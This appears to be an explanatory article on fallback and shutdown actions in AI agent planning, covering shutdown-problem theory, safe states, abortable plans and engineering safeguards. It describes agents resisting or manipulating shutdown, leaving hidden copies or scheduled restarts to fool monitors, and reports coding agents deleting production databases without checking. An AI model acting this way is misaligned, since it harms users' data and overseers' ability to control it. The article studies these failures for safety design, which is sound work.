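# Safe fallback and shutdown actions in AI agent planning

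## Fallback actions and how a planner compares them

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands on a server or steering a robot, and adjusting to the results. A fallback action is an action or short routine that the agent keeps ready because its designers expect it to be acceptable when the main plan is not. The agent might switch itself off, pause briefly, undo its last few changes, or pass the decision to a human.

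Researchers need to answer three questions about fallback and shutdown actions. The first is how designers should represent them in an agent's model of its situation and where they belong in a plan. The second is whether planners that choose actions by expected value neglect them. The third is how training affects the value that an agent places on stopping.

### The parts of a planning agent

Most of the vocabulary comes from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial, error and reward. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives a compact version in which, at each time step, the environment is in some *state* and the agent takes one of the available *actions*. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of states and actions, ending when the agent shuts down. A *terminal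 state* is a state that the environment never leaves once it enters, and formal models often treat shutdown as one. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. If an agent sees only part of the state, its policy can use the history of its observations and actions instead.

The *planner* is the part of the agent that compares courses of action by their predicted results and picks one. It needs a utility for each result, which is a number for how good that result is, and a probability for each result given each course of action. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action with an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5. The probabilities are the agent's own, as Thornley stresses, and may be badly wrong.

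A language-model agent need not have a component that calculates this average. Thornley assumes only that the agent can be modeled as if it had beliefs and preferences, a weaker claim that is enough for most of the arguments about stopping. But the agent does need a fallback action it can choose, and many standard formulations include only actions that serve the task. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) takes the simplest approach for language-model agents, adding a quit action that ends the task at once.

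### Ways of stopping

"Stopping" can mean several actions with different effects. The table shows them for an agent halfway through moving a company's database to a new server.

| Fallback | What the agent does | In the half-finished migration |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Takes no further action, and neither does anything acting for it | Copying ends, and no background job carries on |
| Null action | Does nothing, or refuses, for one step, and keeps running | The agent skips a risky command and looks again at the next step |
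| Undoing | Reverses changes it has made | The agent removes the copied tables and points the website back to the old server |
| Aborting | Gives up the plan partway, and may go on to other work | The agent closes its connections and leaves the old server in charge |
| Deferral | Pauses and leaves the next decision to a human | The agent reports the trouble and waits |

One fallback can interfere with another. Undoing earlier actions takes time, and an agent that shuts down immediately cannot do it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that has begun constructing a building when it is ordered to stop. Letting go of the heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but dismantling what it has built would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days. Other processes may also be running on the agent's behalf. *Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky,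 2016) describes the goal as an agent that suspends itself safely to disk, possibly after safely aborting its plans in progress, and that has built no hidden copy of itself to continue the old work.

The EU AI Act requires a stop procedure that lets a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds that such requirements rarely define what counts as a safe state. Perez contrasts an escalator, where pressing the red button is generally safe, with a process plant, which has to be shut down in sequence. Stopping a database migration is more like shutting down the plant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats halting an agent and reverting its effects as separate duties. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs must do both where necessary.

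Designers can also set the order in which an agent tries its fallbacks. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes such a sequence for a robot that finds none of its candidate actions admissible. The robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that its designers have checked in advance for every state in its operating range. If that fails, it backs up to the most recent state in which it had an admissible action, then searches again with a larger set of candidates, and finally asks a human to take over the controls. Braking can come first because a robot at rest is usually in a safe state. Software has no general equivalent of standing still, and an agent that halts between two database commands may leave the data in a worse condition than either command would have.

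### The database example

Suppose that the migrating agent notices a mismatch between the two servers just before a command that will erase the old copy. Finishing the migration is worth 10. Destroying the data is worth −200. Stopping safely, with the old database intact and the job unfinished, is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that going on destroys the data, then the expected utility of going on is

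10(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 10 − 210*p*.

The expected value of continuing falls below 0, the value of stopping, once the chance of destruction, *p*, exceeds 10/210, or about 4.8%. At a 10% chance of destruction, continuing is worth −11, so the planner should stop. At 2%, it is worth 5.8, so the planner should continue. A 95% chance of success is therefore slightly too low to justify continuing the migration.

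The threshold is *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the agent's possible gain and *L* is its possible loss, both measured from the safe stop. It therefore depends only on the ratio of gain to loss. If losing the data were worth −2,000, the threshold would drop to about 0.5%. Small risks also add up along a trajectory. Five commands that each carry an independent 1% chance of destroying the data together carry about a 4.9% chance, so the whole migration is worth slightly less than not starting it. An agent that compared each command separately with the 4.8% threshold would run all five.

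Models commonly assign a safe stop a value of 0. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes an agent that can either follow its usual policy, for a reward that may be positive or very negative, or abstain, for a reward of 0. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likens shutdown to an emergency stop, whose utility does not depend on the task. This convention is reasonable when stopping is safe, but in practice stopping is often unsafe.

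In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to migrate a website to Amazon's cloud alongside his existing course platform. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that builds and destroys server setups from a written description. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, Grigorev had forgotten to upload the file that records which servers already exist, so the agent began to create duplicates. He stopped it halfway, which left the duplicates in place, then supplied the file and told the agent to clean up. The agent followed the file and issued a "destroy" command that wiped both sites. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that the loss covered two and a half years of course data and all the automated snapshots,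 and that Amazon's support staff needed about 24 hours to restore the database.

The interruption itself did no damage, but it left a mess, and the agent destroyed the data while cleaning up. In the example, a stop that leaves a mess might be worth −15 instead of 0. The threshold for stopping then rises to 25/210, or about 11.9%. At a 10% chance of destruction, continuing (−11) is now better than stopping (−15), so a planner that continued would be comparing the options correctly.

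### Two standards of under-selection

An agent under-selects a fallback if it chooses the fallback less often than the fallback's true value warrants. That value depends on whether one measures it by the agent's own utility function or by its designers'.

Take an agent whose probabilities are accurate and which always picks the action with the highest expected utility by its own utility function. By its own standard it cannot under-select stopping, because whenever stopping is better by that standard, it stops. This is true by definition, but it has a use. Anyone who claims that planners which maximise expected utility choose fallbacks too rarely has to find a fault somewhere, either in the utilities or in the estimates. (An agent that lacks the option altogether, or that does not really maximise, is a different matter.)

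Suppose the agent's utilities are wrong. The designers value the loss of the data at −200, but training has left the agent with a value of −20, so its threshold is now 10/30, or 33%. If the agent knows that the chance of destruction is 10%, it values continuing at 7 and continues. By the designers' utilities, continuing is worth −11. Whenever the risk is between 4.8% and 33%, the agent will continue because its own utilities favor it, even though the designers' utilities favor the fallback. Better information about the servers would not correct this.

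If the agent has the right utilities but estimates the risk at 2% when the evidence supports 10%, it computes a value of 5.8 for going on when the correct value is −11. It then chooses to stop too rarely by both its own standard and the designers', since their utilities are the same, and it needs better information. Not every mistaken estimate does harm, since an agent that puts a 4% risk at 1% still chooses correctly. Errors cause more trouble when they lean towards going on, and picking the option with the highest estimate tends to favour options that the agent has overestimated, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

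An agent can have both faults, and then correcting its estimates may not be enough. An agent that assigns lost data a value of −20 would continue even after correcting its estimate from 2% to 10%.

It is hard to tell from a single incident which fault caused it. Fortune (2026) traces Grigorev's loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. That was an estimation error, and the human operator had a large part in it. The cause is less clear in a second case, from April 2026. PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Jacobs (2026) reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that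 held the live database and its backups. When the founder asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and had neither checked nor asked first.

At face value, this is also an estimation error, but a model's explanation of its own behavior, written afterwards and on request, is weak evidence of what caused that behavior. An agent that estimated the risk correctly but cared too little about losing data could have sent the same command. Distinguishing these causes would require varying the risk and the stakes independently and observing when the agent stops.

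The opposite error is stopping too readily. An agent that stops at a 2% risk gives up 5.8 each time, and its owners will soon look for one that doesn't. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* asks developers to report how often a robot uses its fallbacks as well as how often it collides with something, because a system "that is safe only because it stops constantly is not useful".

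### The shutdown problem

Much of the theory of stopping began with the case where a human orders the agent to stop. Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in *Corrigibility*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2014). They considered an agent that maximises expected utility and has a shutdown button. Its programmers have made only a first, possibly flawed attempt at writing down their goals. Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for the agent's utility function, including that any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands, and found no function that met all five.

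Thornley reduces the shutdown problem to three conditions, which later work has mostly kept. The agent should shut down when a human presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Without the third condition the problem would be trivial, because an agent that never does anything would not interfere with the button.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances, and he drops the ban on causing such requests. If an agent's actions are about to lead to a catastrophe, he sees no reason to assume that it should not encourage humans to switch it off. The objection has some force for fallbacks, since an agent that reports a mismatch in the migration makes it more likely that someone will press the button. But Thornley's ban concerns an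 agent that challenges human control over the button, which an honest warning does not do, so the two positions are closer on this point than their wording suggests.

An agent could meet all three of Thornley's conditions and still choose fallbacks too rarely, because the conditions do not require it to stop before anyone presses the button. People may not have time to press it, since the deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds. Good judgment about when to stop also does not make an agent willing to stop on command. If the migrating agent accurately estimates the risk at 2%, it expects a utility of 5.8 from continuing and 0 from stopping. An order to stop would therefore lower its expected utility by 5.8, which gives it that much reason to prevent the order.

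## How shutdown is represented in the agent's model

The migrating agent loses 5.8 by obeying only because the example assigns a safe stop the value 0, which is a modelling choice. A planner can compare shutdown with other options only if its model represents shutdown. Researchers have represented it in at least five ways.

Suppose the agent works on the migration for two steps and then shuts itself down on request, while a copying job it started earlier keeps running on the old server. Each kind of model would represent this differently.

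| Shutdown as | What the model records |
|---|---|
| An action leading to a terminal state | The agent chose "off" at step 3 and stays in the state "off" |
| An outcome with a fixed utility | 0 |
| A length of trajectory | Two steps of work, then shutdown |
| A switch to a second utility function | Someone pressed the button and the agent's last action was "shut down", so it gets a high score |
| An event separate from the decision to obey | The agent decided to obey, but shutdown did not happen |

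The copying job makes a difference only in the last row. The other models can account for it only if their designers add something.

### Terminal states and trajectory lengths

Nayebi's impossibility proof in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses the simplest model of shutdown. An action called OFF leads from any state to a terminal "null state", which gives a reward of 0 at every later step. This combines the first two rows of the table. The model makes explicit that the agent can stop and when it does, and the planner can easily compare stopping with continuing because all rewards after OFF add up to 0. But the null state keeps no information about the rest of the world, so an agent that stops before touching the database ends up in the same state, with the same value, as one that stops halfway through erasing it.

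In the constructive part of the work, Nayebi splits the state into the environment and a flag that shows whether the agent is on or off. Once the flag is off it stays off, but the environment keeps changing. Such a model can assign a utility of 0 to a clean stop and −15 to a messy one, and it can represent what happens to a half-copied database that customers are still using. However, designers must supply a utility for every condition in which the agent might leave the world. Using one fixed utility for every stop takes much less work, and it does no harm where all stops are alike.

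Other models represent when the agent stops. One commenter on the online essay *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, discussing Thornley's work, writes ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ for a trajectory in which the agent gets a utility of 6 at the first step and 2 at the second, then shuts down at the third. The agent might instead be able to choose ⟨5, 2, 4, shutdown⟩, giving up 1 unit of utility at the first step to run for one step longer. An ordinary planner would compare only the totals, 8 and 11, and choose the longer trajectory. If the model also keeps track of length, designers can give the agent one rule for comparing trajectories of the same length and another for comparing trajectories of different lengths. Thornley's proposal depends on this distinction.

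However, the list of utilities ends when the agent shuts down. If the copying job corrupts the data an hour later, the list doesn't change unless the designers include the expected damage in the utility of an earlier step. The list also doesn't show what ended the run, since a human pressing the button, an agent giving up and a power cut can all produce ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩.

### A second utility function

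Soares and colleagues represent shutdown as a change of goal. In their model, the agent takes a first action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a second action. A normal utility function scores the result if the button has not been pressed, and a separate shutdown utility function scores it if the button has. In the simplest version, the shutdown function gives a high score when the second action counts as shutting down and a low score otherwise.

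This design is appealing because it separates two problems. For Yudkowsky, one is finding a utility function that really means "suspend yourself safely", and the other is building an agent that switches to that function without interfering with the switch. Most of the theory concerns the switch. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* calls the two functions the on-goal and the off-goal, and treats the contents of the off-goal as "flavor text". Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have a shutdown utility function, and admit that this assumption is unrealistic.

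Once someone has pressed the button, the size of the two scores doesn't affect the agent's choice, so scores of 1 and 0 lead to the same choice as scores of 100 and −100. Before the press, the size matters a great deal, because the agent is comparing a future in which it earns the high score with one in which it keeps working.

Suppose an agent will receive a reward of 10 if nobody presses its shutdown button, and it expects a 50% chance that someone will. It can lower that probability to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either change reduces its normal reward by 1.

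- If the high score is 0, leaving the button alone is worth 5. Making a press less likely is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1, so the agent hinders the humans.
- If the high score is 30, leaving the button alone is worth 20. Making a press more likely is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.9, so the agent tries to get itself shut down.
- If the high score is 10, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and both kinds of interference are worth less.

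Soares and colleagues prove the general result that, for any costly action that makes a press less likely, the agent prefers that action to leaving the button alone if the score for shutting down is low enough. If the score is high enough, the same is true of any costly action that makes a press more likely. They consider the second case potentially very dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get the programmers to press it. Several later proposals therefore add a correction that keeps the two utilities equal.

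### Separating the event from the decision

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out shutdown as a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing can influence the next. The core of the diagram is a chain of five variables:

*D*₁ → *H* → *D*₂ → *S* → *U*

Their running example is a future chatbot that tries to maximise the time a person spends talking to it.

1. *D*₁ is the agent's first decision. The chatbot chooses how to conduct the conversation, and it may choose to manipulate the user.
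2. *H* is the human's request. The user either asks the chatbot to shut down, written *H* = 0, or lets it continue. The arrow from *D*₁ is there because the conversation so far can affect what the user asks for.
3. *D*₂ is the agent's second decision, which is whether to do as the user asked.
4. *S* is the shutdown event. *S* = 0 means that the system and any subagents, which are further agents that it has set to work, have all shut down.
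5. *U* is the human's utility. In the example it depends on whether this particular user values the conversation.

An agent that decides to shut down normally does, but the model has separate variables for the decision (*D*₂) and the shutdown itself (*S*) because either can happen without the other. Carey and Everitt give two examples. The agent may be unable to shut down because its first decision created subagents that do not obey. Or the human may switch the system off regardless of what the agent decides.

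The migrating agent is an example of the first case. It started the copying job as part of *D*₁. When the order comes, the agent complies at *D*₂ and its own process ends, but the job keeps running, so *S* is not 0. The agent's mistake was starting a job that its own exit would not stop, and it did nothing wrong when the order came. A model that treats "shut down" as a single action merges *D*₂ with *S* and cannot represent this case. For the same reason, Carey and Everitt define obedience by whether shutdown happens, so an agent that sincerely tries to stop and fails is not obedient.

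The diagram also helps to locate other faults. A chatbot that talks its user out of leaving has acted on the link between *D*₁ and *H*, while one that ignores the user's request to stop has failed at *D*₂. The two faults need different remedies, and a test that only checks how the chatbot responds to such requests would miss the manipulation.

The diagram also gives *S* only two values, so a system with one forgotten job still running counts the same as one that has stopped nothing. It contains only one request. To handle longer runs, Carey and Everitt treat the diagram as a snapshot, in which *D*₂ is the decision at the current step and *D*₁ stands for every decision before it. This works for asking whether the agent would stop now, but not for describing a shutdown that takes hours and whose steps must happen in the right order.

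### The zero point

Carey and Everitt treat 0 as a neutral level of human utility and note that this loses no generality, since adding a constant to a utility function can put the zero anywhere. This is correct if the constant is added to every complete outcome, including shutdown. In reinforcement learning, however, a trajectory's utility is usually the sum of the rewards at its steps, so adding a constant to each step's reward adds more to long trajectories than to short ones.

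Suppose the migration takes twenty steps, and the designers set a reward of −1 for each step, to discourage dawdling, and a bonus of +10 for finishing. Completing the job is worth −20 + 10 = −10 and shutting down now is worth 0, so the agent shuts down immediately. If the designers add 1 to the reward for every step, completing the job is worth 10 and shutting down is still worth 0, so the agent carries on. The servers and data are the same in both cases, but the addition raises the value of finishing by 20 without changing the value of shutting down. In general, if the designers add *c* to the reward for each step, finishing is worth 20*c* − 10, so the agent prefers to finish when *c* is greater than 0.5.

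Even with the original rewards, the agent does not always prefer to quit. If something kept it working for the first eleven steps, only nine would remain, and finishing would be worth −9 + 10 = 1. A designer who tested the agent only at the start would misjudge how it responds to a later chance to stop.

The reversal disappears if the model keeps counting rewards after shutdown. Suppose every trajectory lasts twenty steps and the "off" state also has a reward at each step. Originally, that reward is 0, so stopping totals 0 and finishing totals −10. If the designers add 1 to every step, including those spent in "off", the totals become 20 and 10, and stopping is still better by 10. Whether an agent prefers to stop therefore depends on the task rewards, the reward designers assign to "off", and how many steps that reward lasts.

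In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) model the death of an idealised agent. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. The agent's model of its environment assigns a probability to each possible percept, and these probabilities may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. For example, if the model gives one percept a probability of 0.7 and the only other percept 0.2, the probability of death is 0.1. The agent chooses an action only after a percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again.

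Death can be represented as missing probability or, more familiarly, as a terminal state that produces the same percept forever. For every policy, missing probability provably has exactly the same effect on value as a death state with a reward of 0. So an agent can behave as if death were worth 0 even though nobody has written that number into its design.

The consequences depend on the sign of the other rewards. Consider an agent that knows how its environment works and has at least one action with a nonzero value.

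- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death.
- If rewards are always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

Death is the worst outcome for the agent if rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best if they range from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues note that this is unusual, because in the standard setting, where probabilities add up to 1, shifting the rewards this way doesn't change the ranking of policies. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, but acknowledge that an agent trying to end itself would also be a safety risk.

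These theorems do not cover the twenty-step migration, which mixes negative and positive rewards. Whether the agent prefers shutdown there depends on the expected sum of its remaining rewards. The agents in the proofs are also too powerful for any computer to run, and Martin and colleagues caution that real ones may behave differently. How the end of an episode affects an agent that is still learning from rewards is a separate question. The zero reward also matters in Nayebi's impossibility proof. Nayebi assumes that some states are catastrophic for humans but give the agent a small positive reward. An agent that collects even 0.01 per step in such a state does better than one that goes to the null state for 0.

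If death is the absence of a percept, an agent also cannot learn from it. Martin and colleagues show this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk, so its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it takes falls towards zero, whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as stepping off a cliff, would be fatal. A working agent that kept no record of its past shutdowns could make the same error and come to believe that it is never switched off.

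### What has to stop

Martin and colleagues define death in terms of one policy and its percepts, so an agent can be dead by their definition while everything it started continues. The shutdown utility function that Soares and colleagues first propose has the same problem, because its score depends only on the agent's last action. Once they allow the agent to build other agents, the score must also depend on the first action, since the original hardware may switch off after the agent has built a successor that nobody can stop.

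A definition of shutdown has to reach at least four kinds of leftover activity, and each is hard to catch for a different reason.

Subagents can start subagents of their own. Nayebi handles this by including a "spawn" action and a list of all active subagents in the model. Every subagent must shut down on request, leave the off-switch alone, and start only agents that do the same.

**Delegated jobs** can go to services that are not agents. For example, the migrating agent might ask a cloud service to copy a set of tables. Ending the agent's process does not cancel that request, so the service will finish the job unless somebody cancels it.

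**Scheduled processes** may not be running when the agent stops. If the agent has scheduled a script to delete old tables at 3 a.m., a check at midnight will find nothing running. The definition of shutdown therefore has to cover a period, not only the moment the agent stops.

Copies of the agent, such as the hidden one that Yudkowsky's definition rules out, can resume the old goal without further instructions. The agent's own list of active processes can't be relied on to reveal them, because an agent hiding a copy would leave it off. Checking for copies would require records from the servers where they could run.

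A definition of shutdown can also be too strict. Carey and Everitt write that during shutdown the agent should ideally "cease its influence on the world" and responsibly return control to the user. The first part is impossible if taken literally, because a database that the agent moved last week will keep serving customers from its new location. A workable definition has to distinguish the lasting effects of finished work from processes that are still carrying out the task.

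An agent might also put too much effort into ensuring shutdown. Yudkowsky's description of a shutdown utility function has to rule out an agent that takes over all the matter in the universe to make absolutely sure that it stays off. Soares and colleagues raise a milder version of the problem, in which an agent that had to preserve its ability to shut down no matter what might spend valuable resources checking that ability again and again. They leave open how much time and effort it should spend.

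### Safe states

A modeller can represent shutdown indirectly by naming a set of acceptable states for the agent to end up in. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, call these *safe states*. Their only formal requirement is that an agent that enters the set never leaves it. The modeller chooses the set, which might contain the states in which the agent has switched itself off, or those in which it has handed control to humans for the rest of the run. The modeller can also add conditions, for example that the agent shut down within five minutes of deployment or that it created no remote subagents, although Gunter and colleagues concede that the second may be hard to measure.

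The formal requirement for a "safe" state is weaker than the word suggests. A state in which the agent has erased the database and then switched itself off meets the requirement, so the modeller has to exclude that state.

Gunter and colleagues call a policy *bounded-time safe* if, from any starting state, it is certain to reach a given set of safe states after a finite number of steps. They also call an environment, together with its rewards, (*N*, *ε*)-safe if every policy whose value is within *ε* of the best possible reaches the set in at most *N* steps on average. For language models, which give almost any output some tiny probability, they require only that the agent reach the set with high probability.

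These definitions are easy to satisfy in unhelpful ways. If a random fault switches the agent off with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step, whatever the agent does, the average time to shutdown is at most 1,000 steps, so the environment is safe in the formal sense with *N* = 1,000. An agent that never chose to stop would have about a 37% chance of running for longer than that, and could do a great deal of damage before the fault occurred. Gunter and colleagues list this among their caveats, and add that an agent may resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe, provided it eventually shuts down.

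Their last definition deals with states that merely resemble shutdown. They measure the distance between two states by how much they differ in reward and in what happens next. A set of safe states is *isolated* if no state outside it lies within some fixed distance of it. Without that condition, an agent can "play dead" by moving to a state that is almost identical to "off" but that it can leave. If the chance of waking is 1 in 1,000 per step, the agent stays dormant for about 1,000 steps on average, and a short test will probably not distinguish it from one that has stopped. Similarly, if a migrating agent schedules its own restart for next month and then exits, a monitor that checks only whether its process is running will record a shutdown.

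## Where to place a safe exit in a plan

An agent that shuts down completely while moving a company's database to a new server, with no restart scheduled and no copying job left running, can still leave the company with half a database. The harm depends largely on what the agent did earlier, such as whether it kept the old server running until it had checked the new one. Designers therefore have to build safe exits into the plan before the agent has any reason to use them.

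### Abortable plans

Yudkowsky calls a plan *abortable* if the agent can stop it at any time with very little lasting effect on the world. This effect includes both the steps already taken and the abort subplan the agent then runs. His example is an AI that paints a car pink by building self-replicating nanomachines. Pressing a shutdown button would stop the AI, but might not affect the nanomachines it has already made. In an abortable version of the plan, the AI designs the nanomachines from the start so that all of them, including the replicated ones, destroy themselves on an abort instruction, because it may be unable to change them later.

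The database migration needs a humbler preparation. Suppose the agent can take a snapshot of the old database before it starts, at a cost of 1, and there is a 5% chance that something will force it to stop midway. Without a snapshot, stopping midway costs 50, because staff have to piece the data together from two servers. With a snapshot, it costs 2. The expected costs are:

- without the snapshot, 0.05 × 50 = 2.5
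- with the snapshot, 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.1

The snapshot saves 1.4 on average. More generally, if *q* is the chance of having to stop midway, the snapshot saves 48*q* on average and uses 1, so it is worth taking when *q* is above 1/48, or about 2.1%.

If the planner's model contains no branch in which the migration stops midway, the planner chooses as though *q* were 0. Taking the snapshot then lowers expected utility by 1 and brings no benefit, so the agent skips it. Changing the utility assigned to a midway stop would not change this choice, because the calculation never uses that utility.

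Skipping the snapshot also changes what the agent should do later. In the earlier example, going on was worth 10 − 210*p*, where *p* is the chance of destroying the data. Suppose the destructive command would also wipe the snapshot, as happened to Grigorev's automated ones, so the loss is the same either way. If stopping midway is worth −50 without a snapshot and −2 with one, the agent should go on until *p* reaches 60/210 (about 29%) without a snapshot, or 12/210 (about 5.7%) with one. At a 20% risk, going on is worth −32, which is better than −50 but much worse than −2, so an agent without a snapshot would be right to carry on. Someone who examined only that decision might conclude that the agent undervalued stopping, when its mistake was to begin without a snapshot.

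The phrase "very little lasting effect" also needs a baseline. Suppose customers have placed 300 orders on the new server since the agent switched the website over. Restoring everything to how it was before the migration would delete those orders. But if the migration had never happened, the customers would have placed them on the old server. If the baseline is what would have happened without the migration, a good abort subplan has to copy the 300 orders to the old server, which is harder than restoring a snapshot and gets harder the longer the new server is in use.

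### Checking for an exit before each step

Engineers who build robots and self-driving cars have a general method for keeping an exit available. The agent starts in a state from which it has a verified fallback, and then repeats the same steps:

1. The planner proposes an action.
2. The agent predicts every state that the action could lead to, allowing for errors in its model.
3. It looks for a fallback that works from each of those states. A fallback works if it reaches a safe state and breaks no safety rule on the way.
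4. If the agent finds one, it takes the action and keeps the new fallback in hand.
5. If it finds none, it rejects the action and carries out the fallback that it already has.

The method guarantees by induction that the agent always has a working fallback. The agent starts with one, and it takes an action only after finding a fallback for every state that action may lead to, so it still has one after each step. This holds even if the planner is unreliable, but it fails if the first fallback does not work or if something happens that the predictions left out.

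The check applies to the state after the action. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, needs 40 metres to stop, and replans every half second, during which it covers 10 metres. Its sensors show 60 metres of clear road, and a truck hides whatever lies beyond. After two cycles the car will have 40 metres of clear road left, which is just enough to stop. It must then brake, because a third cycle would leave only 30. If the car checked only whether it could stop from its present position, it would pass the check at 40 metres, drive on for another half second, and no longer be able to stop within the road known to be clear.

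Suppose the migrating agent is about to erase the old database. Its current fallback is to point the website back to the old server, but erasing the database would make that impossible. The agent would then have to restore the snapshot, and nobody has tested whether that works. It should not run the command yet, but it need not abandon the migration, because a database migration, unlike driving a car, usually leaves time to look for a better action. The agent could restore the snapshot on a spare server, confirm that the data are complete, and then propose the erase command again with a verified fallback.

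### Backup trajectories, Simplex and shielding

Engineers build the check in several ways, which differ in what they need to know in advance.

One way to place a safe exit comes from *model predictive control*, in which a controller plans a short sequence of moves, carries out the first, and then plans again from the new position. Fail-safe motion planning for cars adds a backup trajectory to each plan. The backup branches off after the first move and ends in a safe set of states, such as being parked at the roadside. If the next round produces no plan with a valid backup, the car follows the previous backup.

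To verify a backup trajectory, engineers need a model of how the vehicle moves, limits on the model's errors, and predictions of what other road users might do. They also have to choose the safe set. The method can fail if the predictions omit something, such as a cyclist riding against the traffic, or if the vehicle reaches the safe set as planned but the set turns out not to be safe.

The *Simplex architecture* uses two controllers and a monitor. A complex controller, which nobody has fully verified, does the normal work. Engineers verify a simple controller and work out the states from which it can recover. The monitor switches control to the simple controller before the system leaves those states. Safety depends only on the monitor and the simple controller, so the complex controller can be of any kind, including a neural network.

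In the migration, a language model could serve as the complex controller, and the simple one could be a 50-line script that points the website back to the old server. Engineers can test such a script thoroughly. The script works only while the old server exists, so the monitor has to intervene before the model runs any command that would erase that server. A monitor that watched for error messages would not work here, since an erase command can run without producing any.

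*Shielding* places a filter between the agent and its environment that blocks unsafe actions. Engineers write a safety rule and a simplified model of how actions change the state. They use these to compute which actions in each state leave the agent able to follow the rule from then on. Because the computation covers future states, a correct shield also blocks actions that are harmless in themselves but lead to a state where every option breaks the rule.

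A handwritten list of forbidden commands is a much weaker filter because it does not look ahead and covers only what its writer thought of. At PocketOS, a list that blocked commands for deleting databases might not have helped, since the agent deleted a whole storage volume.

All of these methods need a reliable model of what actions do. Engineers can often supply one for a vehicle, whose motion follows known physics, but not for an agent that may run any command on a company's servers. They can, however, give the agent fewer and more predictable tools. For example, many databases support *transactions*, in which a group of changes takes effect only when the agent issues a "commit" command. Until then, the agent can cancel the whole group and leave the data unchanged. If the agent also lacks permission to delete backups, engineers have far fewer outcomes to check. Cancelling a transaction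 can't undo a sent email or a payment, so those actions need their own fallbacks.

### Points of no return

A point of no return is an action after which no available fallback leads to an acceptable state. The exits in the database migration change as it proceeds.

| The agent has just | Its exit is now |
|---|---|
| taken a snapshot | Stop, since nothing has changed |
| copied the tables to the new server | Delete the copies |
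| switched the website to the new server | Copy new orders back, then switch the website back |
| erased the old database | Restore the snapshot, then recover the orders placed since |
| deleted the snapshot | None, if the new server fails |

The order of the steps is therefore part of the safety design. An agent that erased each old table right after copying it, to free disk space, would do the same work but pass the point of no return at the first table. Leaving the deletions until last keeps an exit open for most of the job, but requires running two servers for a while.

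Plaut prefers the term *irreparable* to *irreversible*, because people can adequately repair some errors that they can't reverse. The agent cannot unsend an email that gives customers the wrong date for the migration, but a correction an hour later may be good enough. If the agent treated every irreversible action as a point of no return, it would have to stop before sending any email. What counts as adequate repair depends on the values of the people affected, so the agent cannot determine it from the state of the servers.

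A check is most useful just before an irreversible action. Suppose the agent is about to erase the old copy, and there is a 3% chance that doing so will destroy the data. Stopping now is worth 0 and going ahead is worth 10 − 210 × 0.03 = 3.7, so going ahead is better. Now suppose the agent can first run a check that always reveals the problem, with a penalty of 1 for running it. The agent then finishes 97% of the time and stops the other 3%, so the plan is worth 0.97 × 10 − 1 = 8.7, more than twice as much. Running the same check after the erase command would incur the same penalty, but the agent could no longer act on the result.

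Anthropic gives similar advice in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company warns that waiting for human input can waste a lot of time on long tasks, and asks Claude to look for ways to keep working in the meantime. But it says the moment before a potentially destructive action is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that before such an action, an agent should prepare for the possibility that its plan fails or the system shuts down abruptly. It can back up the current state, try a dry run, or record what it has done and how to reverse it. A planner with no stopping branch would skip these preparations. The agent should also prefer actions that it can easily reverse itself to those that the user would have to reverse. If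 asked to delete old promotional emails, for example, it should offer to archive them instead.

A point of no return can also pass while the agent does nothing. If a cloud provider deletes snapshots after seven days, an agent that pauses on the sixth day and waits over a weekend for an answer will lose the snapshot it needs for a safe exit.

Past some points in a plan, stopping is more dangerous than continuing. Before each takeoff, airline pilots calculate a speed called V1. Below V1, they can abandon the takeoff and brake. Above it, there may be too little runway left to stop, so after an engine failure they normally take off and return to land. Their fallback for the same fault can therefore change from braking to flying within a second.

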